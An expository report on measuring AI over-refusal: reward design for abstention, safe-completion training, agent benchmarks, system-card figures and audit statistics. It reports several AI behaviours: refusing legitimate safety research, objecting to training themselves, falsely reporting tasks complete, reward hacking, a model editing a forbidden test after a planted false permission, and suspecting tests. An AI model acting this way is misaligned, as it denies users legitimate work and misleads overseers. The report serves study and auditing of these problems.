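Kalai and colleagues want each question to state how confident a model should be before it answers. For a target of *t*, a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" would score 0. Putting that penalty into the formula above, with no flags and no credit for refusing, gives a threshold of exactly *t*. A target of 90% requires a penalty of 9 points. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but its formula yields 3.)

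They want the target stated because the best behavior depends on it. An agent with a 50% chance of repairing a database should try if a failed repair would leave the data unchanged, but not if it could destroy the only copy. If the agent doesn't know which case applies, it can't choose well, even if it judges its own ability accurately.

This argument concerns questions a model can't answer, whereas over-refusal concerns work it can do. A developer may need to reward a model more for declining questions it can't answer and less for refusing work it can do, which isn't possible if every refusal earns the same fixed credit.

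An agent trained only on pass or fail scores gains nothing by refusing, so any incentive to refuse has to come from something else in its training, such as a safety score or a penalty for flagged actions.

### A search agent that stopped answering

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that agents learn to refuse because refusing is rewarded. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong answer 0, and they varied the score for saying that there wasn't enough information. Some agents started with reinforcement learning, while others first trained on 5,000 example searches by a stronger model.

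| Starting point | Credit for refusing | Questions refused | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example searches | 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% |
| No example searches | 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Example searches first | 0 | 1.2% | 55.2% |
| Example searches first | 0.20 | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| Example searches first | 0.80 | 44.1% | 42.6% |

A credit of 0.05 points for refusing made the first agent refuse almost everything. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the designer didn't intend, but refusing everything was a poor way to raise the score. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so answering scored better on average whenever the chance of being right was above 5%. The agent trained without the credit was right about half the time, and would have averaged 0.49 points by answering, compared with 0.05 by refusing.

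The training method probably explains the collapse. The agent makes several attempts at each question, and the method rewards each attempt according to how its score compares with the others. If one attempt is a refusal and the rest are wrong answers, the refusal scores highest, and the usual rescaling of scores within the group makes a credit of 0.05 count as much as a credit of 1. An agent that can't yet search well will produce many such groups. Once it refuses nearly everything, it no longer makes the attempts it needs to learn to search.

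Training moved both agents that had seen example searches toward refusing, but they followed the incentive less closely. The agent trained with a credit of 0.20 averaged 0.54 points per question, slightly less than the 0.55 it would have earned by behaving like the agent trained without credit, so it refused too much even under the scoring it was trained on. The agent trained with a credit of 0.80 refused too little, averaging 0.78 points when refusing every question would have earned 0.80.

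The researchers propose varying the credit for refusing. They first measure how often the model answers each question correctly, then give less credit for refusing questions it usually gets right. They also cut the credit when the agent refuses more often than those measurements predict. With this scoring, an agent that started without example searches avoided the collapse, refusing 24.6% of questions and answering 45.9% correctly. Measuring the model's ability in advance takes extra computation, and that ability can change during training.

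A reward can also fail to teach refusal. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gave 0 points for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, but the models rarely refused during training, so they had too few examples to learn from. The researchers had to convert failed attempts into artificial refusals and add them to the training data. A model that already refuses often, perhaps because of earlier safety training, would produce more refusals to learn from.

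Both papers are about questions a model may be unable to answer. They don't show that agents learn to cite safety because doing so scores well.

### OpenAI's change to the reward

OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5, which changes the reward for a safety refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how this approach replaced a method that taught models either to comply fully or to refuse.

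The model first learns from examples to answer harmless requests directly, give general guidance when the details would be dangerous, and otherwise decline with a reason and an alternative. In the reinforcement stage, one grader scores the response's safety and another scores its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two scores.

Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores makes a bare refusal a poor choice. Suppose a refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness. Its reward is 0.1, while equally safe general guidance with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6. If the graders added the scores instead, the refusal would earn 1.1 out of a possible 2, more than the 1.0 for a fully helpful but unsafe answer. With multiplication, the unsafe answer earns nothing.

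Declining can still score well, because the helpfulness grader also gives credit for clear reasons and useful alternatives. Training therefore favors a helpful refusal whenever a full answer is likely to lose too many safety points. If the safety grader is too strict about a legitimate subject, the model will still learn to withhold the details under the new reward.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, changing only the safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and sampled four responses to each. On dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, the safe-completion version was safer and slightly more helpful. They also compared two released models. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use requests and more helpful, but the two models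 differ in many ways besides safety training.

The benefit is clearer in biology. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless, the safe-completion version was as safe as the other version and scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale.

People who didn't see OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. They compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, including harmless and dual-use requests. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the other version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

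These results are weaker evidence about over-refusal than about helpfulness in general. In the controlled comparison on ChatGPT prompts, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point, and only slightly on harmless ones. Refusing malicious requests blocks little legitimate work. The automated helpfulness scores also exclude every unsafe answer, so the two versions' averages cover different sets of answers.

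One of the paper's examples shows what a legitimate user may lose. The user asks for the electrical details needed to set off a firework composition from a distance. The older model, o3, gave the details when the wording was neutral and refused when the wording was more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the details even with the neutral wording, and instead gave a list of questions for a supplier and a circuit template without numbers. GPT-5's behavior is more consistent and probably safer, but a professional planning a permitted display would get less from it than from o3.

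### What a partial answer means for an agent

The safe-completion graders are given only the user's prompt and the model's final response, which isn't enough to grade an agent. Suppose an agent repairing a compromised server deletes the wrong directory and then writes a careful message explaining the risks of deletion. A grader that reads only the message could give the agent full marks. Grading an agent properly means scoring its tool calls and the state it leaves the system in.

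General guidance is also less useful from an agent. A good overview helps someone who asks how to harden a server, but someone who told an agent to harden it and got only an overview still has an unprotected server.

Partial action can be worse than no action. In *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks agents to cancel a flight and rebook on the next one. Some agents canceled the flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then told the user that they couldn't rebook. The refusal was honest, but it came after the user had lost the original seat. An agent has to check whether it can finish the task before it takes a step it can't undo.

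*AgentAbstain* gives no credit for such late refusals. Each of its 263 tasks comes in two versions, one that the agent should carry out and one with a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop. The agent scores only if it handles both correctly, so always refusing scores 0%, as does always acting. An agent that acts at random with probability *a* gets both right with probability *a*(1 − *a*), which is never more than 25%.

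The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Liu and colleagues found that a model's skill at ordinary tasks was a poor predictor of whether it would stop when it should. Training agents only to complete more tasks is therefore unlikely to fix either over-refusal or carrying on when they should stop.

### Research assistants that declined safety research

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found frequent refusals while looking for sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the user and made up the tool results.

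The researchers combined a goal with a method, such as writing training examples or summarizing experiments. Some goals concerned safety, such as weakening a model's tendency to preserve itself or stopping it from making unjustified reports of wrongdoing. Others were routine, such as improving a model's math. The researchers also varied whether the work would change the model under test or a different one, and whether the assistant worked alone.

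The researchers found no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help. Both refused safety-related work much more often than routine work, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused far less. The researchers show these refusal rates only in charts, without exact percentages.

The two models gave three main kinds of reason for refusing. They objected to the purpose of the research, for example on the grounds that some self-preservation is valid and worth keeping. They objected to helping train themselves. They also said some changes to production models or training data were too far-reaching to make without human approval, though they sometimes offered recommendations instead. This last objection may be sound if nobody has approved the change, so some of these refusals may not be over-refusals.

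The models' stated reasons don't show what caused the refusals. The models sometimes objected to training themselves, but the overall refusal rate didn't change when the research concerned a different model. The simulated user also caused some refusals. It was told to look for misbehavior, and it sometimes made harmless tasks more objectionable. For example, it turned a task about a model's math into one about solving students' homework for them.

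Some models may also have suspected a test. When run without written reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that possibility in 26.5% of cases and Opus 4.5 Preview in 12.7%. But similar refusals happened during AISI's real work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text that described the test scenarios. In another project, it refused to edit transcripts for an experiment on whether models can tell they are being tested. It agreed after a researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, but Opus 4.5 Preview refused even with the explanation.

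These refusals don't prove that the models were trying to score well. The scenarios offered no points for refusing, and whether a model refused depended mainly on the purpose of the research. A model that drops its refusal after reading an explanation also seems more likely to have misjudged the task than to have been avoiding work.

One finding does resemble score-seeking. When the assistants worked alone, both models often used a tool to report that a task was complete without attempting it. If a company counted those reports as successes, refusing would have scored as well as doing the work. But an assistant that stopped without using the tool received repeated messages telling it to continue, so reporting completion may have been the easiest way to end the session. In some runs, the models did start the task after two or three of these messages.

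UK AISI tested newer models in April 2026 with an expanded set of 297 scenarios, all of which required the model to work alone. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports almost no refusals by Claude Mythos Preview or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.7. The two rounds of testing used different scenarios, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the models improved. When asked, all the models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, which adds some doubt about whether they would behave the same way in deployment.

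Models that almost never refuse may also leave work unfinished. In the paper behind that report, Kirk, Souly and colleagues note that all four models they tested sometimes completed tasks only in part. A model may stop partway because it objects to the task, misunderstands it or runs into difficulty. A company that counts only refusals would miss the unfinished work in all three cases.

### Impossible tasks and the wording of instructions

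Stopping is sometimes the right response, and an agent's instructions can determine how it stops. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave three models seven software repair tasks. Each task had a real bug that the agent could fix and a test that no correct fix could pass. The agent wasn't allowed to edit the test. It could keep working, ask a question, escalate to a human, defer, refuse or stop. Each run could last up to 50 turns.

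Zhang compared two sets of instructions. The strict version listed exactly what the agent could not change but left open what to do about a contradictory test. The other, taken from an existing benchmark, told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test. The table combines runs under four conditions and, for the strict version, two sets of tools.

| Model | Escalated, strict instructions | Refused, strict instructions | Escalated, benchmark instructions | Refused, benchmark instructions |
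|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 of 53 | 0 of 53 | 6 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 53 | 0 of 53 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 of 37 | 10 of 37 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

Fable 5.1 always called for a human under the strict instructions but usually just stopped under the benchmark's instructions. In teams of three different models with the same tools, escalations fell from 15 to 1 over seven runs when the instructions changed. The exact rates are uncertain because each model had only two to seven runs in each combination of condition, instructions and tools, with all seven repairs counted together, and because the two sets of instructions differ in several ways. Still, a company could greatly change its human reviewers' workload by rewriting one sentence.

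Zhang also tested whether punishment makes agents more cautious. In one condition, the agent read that another agent had edited the forbidden test without penalty. In another, it read that someone had blocked and reversed that edit as a violation. No model refused the task or edited the test in either condition. With the benchmark's instructions, Fable 5.1 escalated in four of seven runs after reading about the reversal, compared with two of seven without it. Sol's escalations rose slightly with one set of tools and fell with the other.

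This result is weak evidence about the penalty *c* in the formula, which could make an agent avoid difficult but legitimate work. Nobody threatened the agent itself, and the penalty it read about was for breaking a rule, not for trying and failing.

A false claim of permission had a larger effect. Under the strict instructions, Gemini refused in seven of nine runs when a message claimed that a human had authorized editing the test, compared with three of eight when the message made no such claim. It often treated the claim as a security threat. Sol, when it had tools that made editing easy, accepted the claim and edited the test in two of seven runs. An attacker who plants a false permission might therefore get one model to take a forbidden action and another to refuse.

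These runs show that agents facing the same obstacle may escalate, refuse or stop depending on the model and its instructions, even when none of those choices earns points. They don't measure over-refusal, because refusing to edit the test was correct.

### Learned strategy or misplaced caution

There is little direct evidence that agents learn to refuse legitimate work because refusing scores better. The search-agent experiment shows that this can happen, but it used one small model and rewarded admissions of missing information, not safety refusals, with a credit that the researchers chose for the test. No one appears to have published a case in which changing only the reward for safety refusals led a capable, tool-using agent to start avoiding legitimate tasks.

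There is better evidence for overgeneralized caution. Both Xue and colleagues and Li and Zhao trained models on examples of refusal, and those models then refused harmless requests. Shortcut learning explains such refusals without assuming that the agent compares the value of refusing with the value of trying. It could also explain why the refusals AISI observed clustered around certain research goals, but AISI didn't examine the models' training.

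The two explanations overlap because the caution also comes from rewards. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, train a small model to reason about harmful requests before answering them safely. The score for the final answer to a harmful request depends only on its safety, so a bare refusal can earn full marks. If the model trained only on harmful requests, refusing everything would earn the highest score for the answer and be the simplest habit to learn. To prevent this, they add harmless requests and score those answers for helpfulness.

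After training, an agent that has learned to refuse as a strategy should refuse more or less often as it learns that the payoff has changed, whereas an overcautious agent should keep refusing requests that resemble harmful ones. If a company stops counting refusals as successes on its dashboard, neither agent will change unless the new score is also used in its training or instructions.

Developers can act before settling the question by adding legitimate tasks that closely resemble harmful ones and giving credit only for completing them, so that refusing earns nothing on those tasks. Matched examples of this kind also reduced overgeneralized caution in Xue and colleagues' tests. The grader still has to check that the agent did the work, because otherwise the agent could earn the same credit by reporting completion without attempting the task.

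## How to measure and audit refusals and escalations

Scoring an agent on finished work requires legitimate tasks with checkable results. Early tests of over-refusal instead measured whether chat models answered harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

### From chat questions to agent tasks

XSTest and OR-Bench are two widely used tests of this kind. XSTest contains safe questions with sensitive wording, such as how to kill a computer process, and OR-Bench covers a broader range of subjects. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, and had another model classify each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. Its over-refusal rate is the share of replies classified as either kind of refusal.

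A chat test can't show whether an agent would do the work. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) pairs 110 harmful agent tasks, each requiring two to eight tools, with harmless versions. One harmful task is to order a forged passport, and its harmless version is to report a lost passport to a consulate. The researchers wanted the harmless versions to measure ability, so they wrote them to avoid refusals. An agent that stops at anything suspicious could therefore still do well on them.

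*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a second model to detect refusals. This model reads every message the agent writes, since some refusals come after several tool calls. For the harmless tasks, the paper reports how often the agent refuses and how well it performs when it doesn't. Reporting both helps to distinguish an agent that refuses tasks from one that can't do them.

A benign task used to measure over-refusal must look as suspicious as its harmful counterpart and differ only in being harmless. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) does this with four versions of each task, which use the same tools and a similar sequence of steps.

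| Version | Looks risky? | Authorized? | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benign | No | Yes | Complete it |
| Hard benign | Yes | Yes | Complete it |
| Covert malicious | No | No | Stop |
| Openly harmful | Yes | No | Stop |

They ran 17 systems on 1,000 such families. The next table gives six of the results.

| Model | Hard benign tasks completed | Covert malicious tasks handled safely |
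|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

These are completion rates, so GPT-5.5 didn't necessarily refuse the other 71.3%. SmolLM3-3B is a very small model that handled only 2.6% of all four versions correctly, so its low score mostly reflects a lack of ability.

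The easy benign tasks provide a baseline for the hard ones. Opus 4.8 handled 80.3% of all tasks correctly, counting a safe stop as correct on the forbidden ones. Even if it handled every forbidden task correctly, it must have completed at least about 81% of the easy benign tasks to reach that total, twice its rate on the hard ones. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 35%, which isn't enough to determine how much of its failure was due to caution.

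The two Qwen results also suggest that the original model left authorized work undone out of caution. If the uncensored version differs only in its tendency to refuse, the original could have done most of that work. But the uncensored version was also much worse at stopping when it should.

Yang and colleagues count a failed task as over-refusal only when the agent refused, stopped, gave a useless fallback answer or avoided a necessary step while it still had a safe way to finish. The record must also show that the agent misjudged safety or permission. An auditor can use this definition directly, but someone has to read the record of each failed task.

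Human and automatic helpfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, were within one point of each other in 91% of comparisons. The pass mark is 2, so a response scored 1 by one method and 2 by the other counts towards that 91% even though it passes under only one of them.

### Chat refusals are a poor guide to tool calls

*Behavior Beyond Text*, published in October 2026, tested whether a model's refusal in chat predicts what it does with tools. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appears in three forms: as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus jailbreak-style pressure. The researchers judged tool calls with 20 fixed rules, such as one that flags a call without a required approval number.

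The last two columns cover only the harmful requests that each model had refused in chat.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, ordinary prompt | Unsafe tool call, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

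Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to make an unsafe call afterwards. The largest gap the paper reports, 66%, comes from Qwen under pressure.

Command R's low figure partly reflects how seldom it uses tools. With ordinary prompts, it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. On harmless requests, it called a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama. A test that counted only unsafe calls would rank Command R as the safest of the five but would not show that it might also leave legitimate work undone.

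The study has some limits. The tool prompts name specific tools and the chat prompts don't, so the difference in wording may explain part of the gap. The models only proposed tool calls, which were never run. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs. Because the gap concerns harmful requests, the study doesn't directly show that chat tests mismeasure over-refusal. But it does show that models can behave differently in chat and when using tools, which is enough reason to test agents on their actions.

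An agent can write a refusal and still act on the request. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models a web address and a harmful request, and found a written refusal alongside 33.6% of the harmful tool calls. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it often gave a harmful answer from memory, so 67.2% of requests ended in harm. An auditor therefore has to check both the agent's text and its actions.

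Their control, which is easy to copy, was to ask the models to summarize the page at the same address. The models called the tool 95% to 100% of the time, so the low call rates on harmful requests didn't come from an inability to use it.

### What system cards report

Developers publish a system card with test results when they release a model. Anthropic's cards include a test of how often a model refuses single harmless requests, with no agent work. The *Claude 4 1 System Card* gives an over-refusal rate of 0.08% (± 0.09%) for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05% (± 0.07%) for Opus 4. If the company used the standard formula, those margins fit about three refusals in 4,000 answers for Opus 4.1 and two for Opus 4, too few to show which model refuses less.

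Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, according to the LessWrong commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*. The refusals mostly concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. An average over all subjects therefore understates how often a security team's legitimate requests are refused.

The summaries of later cards describe the results without percentages. In July 2026, Anthropic put Opus 5's over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests".

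Yet in *CyberDualEval*, the benchmark of security requests described earlier, Opus 5.5 refused almost half of the requests to explain a software flaw. Both results can be true because *CyberDualEval* covers only security and counts blocks by the provider's filters, which a test of the model alone would miss. Anthropic ran its agent tests of Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

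In those tests, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it also refused malicious tasks least often. The first result alone would look like an improvement.

The definition of a false positive can also make the rate look better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", so a harmless request that Anthropic deliberately blocks as part of its safety margin doesn't count. Under that definition, a company could widen the margin, block more legitimate work and still report fewer false positives.

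Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer classifier blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with a drop of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If all the blocks fell into those two subjects, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. The report gives no starting rate, so the drop could be from 4% of requests to 1.8% or from 0.4% to 0.18%. It also doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

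### Quantities to record

A company can calculate most of what it needs from its own records. The figures in this table are invented, and the row on appeals describes a provider with many customers.

| Quantity | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on matched benign tasks | Tasks refused ÷ tasks run | 18 of 400 (4.5%) |
| Tasks abandoned or partly done without a stated refusal | Such tasks ÷ tasks run | 26 of 400 (6.5%) |
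| Escalations per 1,000 actions | Escalations ÷ actions × 1,000 | 600 in 50,000 actions (12) |
| Share of escalations upheld | Cases where the reviewer agrees the action should not go ahead ÷ escalations answered | 27 of 540 (5%) |
| Share expired unanswered | Escalations that reach the time limit ÷ all escalations | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Waiting time | Time from the request to the answer or the time limit | Average of 2 minutes if answered, 60 if not |
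| Reversals on appeal | Blocks reversed ÷ blocks appealed | 120 of 200 (60%) |

If the company counted only stated refusals, it would report 18 failures, even though the agent left 44 tasks unfinished. Some of the other 26 may be ordinary mistakes. The company can estimate how many by running the easy benign version of each task, which has no suspicious content.

The average waiting time for the 540 answered escalations is two minutes, but including the 60 that expired raises it to 7.8 minutes. A team that reports only answered requests could make its average look better by letting the difficult ones expire. It should also report the median and the slowest 5%, because an average can hide a few very long waits.

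A low share of upheld escalations can have causes other than an overly strict gate. When harmful actions are rare, even a good gate raises mostly false alarms. The reviewers may also be approving everything. Most of the testers Anthropic hired, for example, approved a dangerous command it had planted. A company can check its reviewers by mixing in harmful and harmless cases with known answers. The harmful ones should be unable to run even if a reviewer approves them.

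### An audit of 400 tasks

Suppose an auditor runs 400 matched benign tasks and the agent refuses 18. The measured rate is 4.5%, but a different set of 400 tasks would give a somewhat different result. Wilson's method, which works better for low rates than the usual plus-or-minus formula, gives a 95% interval of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.045, *n* = 400 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 2.9% to 7.0%. The company can say that its agent refuses several percent of such tasks, but it can't say that the refusal rate is within a 5% limit.

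The interval is too narrow if many tasks are variations of one another. Suppose the auditor made the 400 tasks by rewording 40 originals ten times each, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.3. The test provides about as much information as 108 independent tasks, and the interval widens to roughly 1.9% to 10.2%. *Behavior Beyond Text* accounts for this by treating each group of related prompts as one unit when it calculates uncertainty.

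Suppose the company updates the agent, which then refuses 10 of the same 400 tasks. Based on the totals alone, the drop from 4.5% to 2.5% could easily be chance. Comparing the results task by task can give the auditor stronger evidence. If the old version also refused all ten, then eight tasks improved and none got worse, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If instead 15 improved and seven got worse, the totals are the same but the evidence is much weaker.

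Labeling errors can matter as much as the sample size. A judge model that wrongly marks 2% of completed tasks as refusals would add about eight false refusals to the 18 real ones. With so few cases, a person can read every marked refusal and a random sample of the rest.

The auditor should also run some tasks late in a session. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Llama-3.3-70B refused 0.6% of ordinary tasks in a fresh session but 8.2% after three examples of refusal. An audit that starts every task in a new session would miss most of these refusals.

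### The appeal trap

Suppose a provider blocks 10,000 requests, customers appeal 200, and staff reverse 120. The 60% reversal rate describes only the appealed blocks. Customers are more likely to appeal when they are sure the block was wrong, when the work matters and when they have time. Others may switch to another model without complaining.

Of 10,000 blocks, staff have confirmed that 120 were mistakes and 80 were correct, and they know nothing about the other 9,800. The share of blocks that were mistakes could therefore be anywhere from 1.2%, if all of those 9,800 were correct, to 99.2%, if all were wrong. Better handling of appeals wouldn't narrow that range much. The appeal counts that platforms publish under European law have the same limitation.

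A random sample narrows the estimate. Suppose reviewers examine 400 of the 10,000 blocks, chosen at random, and find 32 mistakes. That is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5.7% to 11.1%, or roughly 570 to 1,110 mistaken blocks in total. Appeals would then have corrected about 11% to 21% of those mistaken blocks.

The reviewers shouldn't know which blocks customers appealed, since that could influence their judgment. They also need enough context to tell whether the work was legitimate, and the provider may not have it. The provider could ask the sampled customers for details, but if only satisfied or angry customers reply, the sample is no longer random. The provider should therefore report how many cases it couldn't decide.

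A sample of blocked actions also excludes any harmful actions that the gate allowed. If one in 10,000 allowed actions is harmful, a random sample of 400 will almost certainly contain none. Testing the gate with known harmful tasks is a more practical way to find these errors.

### Tests for strategic refusal

A refusal rate doesn't show why an agent refuses. An auditor can learn more by changing one feature of the task at a time.

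One test varies a task's difficulty while keeping its danger the same. For example, the agent might repair a login system with the same permissions, commands and warnings each time. The error message names the faulty line in the easy version, but the agent has to find it in the hard version. An agent that refuses because the task looks dangerous should refuse both about equally often. If refusing earns credit, an agent that has learned to maximize its score should refuse the hard version more often, because its chance of success is more likely to be so low that refusing has a higher expected score than trying.

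An auditor can also remove the credit for refusing by telling the agent, in a random half of the runs, that a refusal scores zero. If the agent's behavior doesn't change, the developer may have to retrain a copy with the new scoring. The instruction could also pressure the agent to comply with everything, so the test needs matched harmful tasks. If the agent becomes equally willing to do those, the result is weak evidence about whether its refusals were strategic.

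After a refusal, the auditor can also ask the agent to attempt the task in an isolated copy of the environment, where mistakes do no damage. If the agent succeeds, it didn't refuse because it was unable to do the task. A failure is weaker evidence that it was unable, because the agent may have tried less hard or made a chance mistake.

| Test | Overcautious agent | Score-seeking agent | Incapable agent |
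|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task, same hazard | About as many refusals | More refusals | More failures or admissions of inability |
| No credit for refusing | Little change | Fewer refusals | More failed attempts |
| Attempt in an isolated copy | Usually succeeds | Succeeds on some tasks | Fails |

No single row distinguishes all three, and a real agent may be a mixture of them. Yang and colleagues provide evidence on ability but not on motive. They trained a helper model to correct an agent's reasoning before each action. With its help, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the hard benign tasks, up from 28.7%. Its safety on the covert malicious tasks stayed at 99.5%, but its safety across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. So GPT-5.5 could probably have done many of the tasks it originally left unfinished, though the helper may have contributed some skill.

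Length is the main confound in the difficulty test. Hard tasks often come with longer documents, which contain more words that can trigger a refusal, so an overcautious agent could appear to be refusing strategically. The auditor can avoid this by using the same documents in the easy and hard versions of the task and changing only what the agent has to work out.

Models can also refuse less often during longer tasks. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that work with images. When the models had tools, the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and it was higher in runs with more tool calls. Repeating the original request just before the final answer restored some refusals, so the models may have partly lost track of that request.

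The agent's stated reason can help, but agents often don't give one. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals by whether they cited harm, missing ability, both or neither. About two thirds of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful requests cited neither. A log needs a code for "no reason given" so that reviewers don't have to guess the reason.

Finally, the agent may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Testing the agent on real past tasks, with private details replaced, may reduce this problem.

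### Signs of a flood

An attacker who sets off gates on purpose will often leave a pattern in the log. Suppose a review team normally gets about 100 escalations a day, spread over many documents. Today it gets 250, and 160 of them came just after an agent read one particular file. The other 90 are close to the team's usual daily total.

Sudden clusters can also form around one source, such as an account or supplier, or around a repeated phrase. Grouping by phrase is the easiest to evade because an attacker can reword the text for each file. The log should record how long each check takes, since planted text can slow a check without causing a refusal.

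Some clusters of blocked tasks have innocent causes. If the increase begins with a new classifier version and affects unrelated documents, the update is more likely to be the cause than any one file. Staff can rerun a few blocked tasks without the suspect file, and if the agents then finish, the file is the cause. Staff still have to find out who changed the file and why, because a legitimate security manual can trigger the same safety check.

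Alarms for clusters produce false positives too. If a company watches 1,000 documents and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking unusual on any day, it will get about one false alarm a day. An alarm that detects only sudden changes will also miss an attacker who adds false escalations slowly. The team should also track its spare capacity, which will shrink as false escalations build up.

### Why neither rate works alone

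The refusal rate on harmful or benign tasks alone can mislead, because an agent can score perfectly on harmful tasks by refusing everything and on benign tasks by refusing nothing. Tuning a model to improve only one of these rates can bring it close to either extreme. *Behavior Beyond Text* adjusted the internal signal it associated with refusal until the models made almost no unsafe calls. In Mistral and Llama, this also removed 87% to 90% of the calls on harmless requests.

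Adding a safety check can also improve an agent's safety score while reducing the legitimate work it completes. GuardAgent, a system that writes a program to check an agent's actions, raised GPT-5.5's safety on *AgentBoundary*'s covert malicious tasks from 99.5% to 99.9%, but the model's completion of hard benign tasks fell from 28.7% to 18.2%. A safety team rewarded only for the safety score would still have reason to adopt GuardAgent.

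A low completion rate on harmful tasks can also be misleading, because an agent may fail at them without refusing. *SafeArena* (2025), a test of web agents on safe and harmful tasks, therefore counts refusals separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of the harmful requests, which helps explain why it completed fewer of them than other models did.

Yang and colleagues state the goal as completing as many authorized tasks as possible while keeping unsafe actions below a fixed limit. A company could set the limit first, then choose the version of the agent that completes the most benign work within it. The set of harmful tasks has to be large enough to test the limit, because an agent that does nothing unsafe in 100 harmful tasks could still have a true rate of unsafe actions of almost 4%.

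Refusal and escalation figures also make poor targets. A team can cut escalations by letting more actions through, and cut waiting time by approving every request immediately. It can reduce stated refusals by having the agent return vague or partial work instead, though checking the final state of each task catches this.

### Who could audit, and with which logs

The company that uses the agent is often the best judge of whether work was legitimate, because it knows who had permission to do what. Cisco Talos, a security research group, advises organizations to audit their own refusal rates and prepare a fallback model. It calls the rate the most direct measure of how much safeguards hinder a security team. The rate is a good place to start, but the number of hours lost would be a better measure.

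The model's provider can see blocks across all its customers and knows which classifier caused each one, but it has an interest in the result. Outside evaluators are more independent, but they need access to the product that customers use. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Testing the underlying model can't by itself show how often Fable's classifiers block legitimate work.

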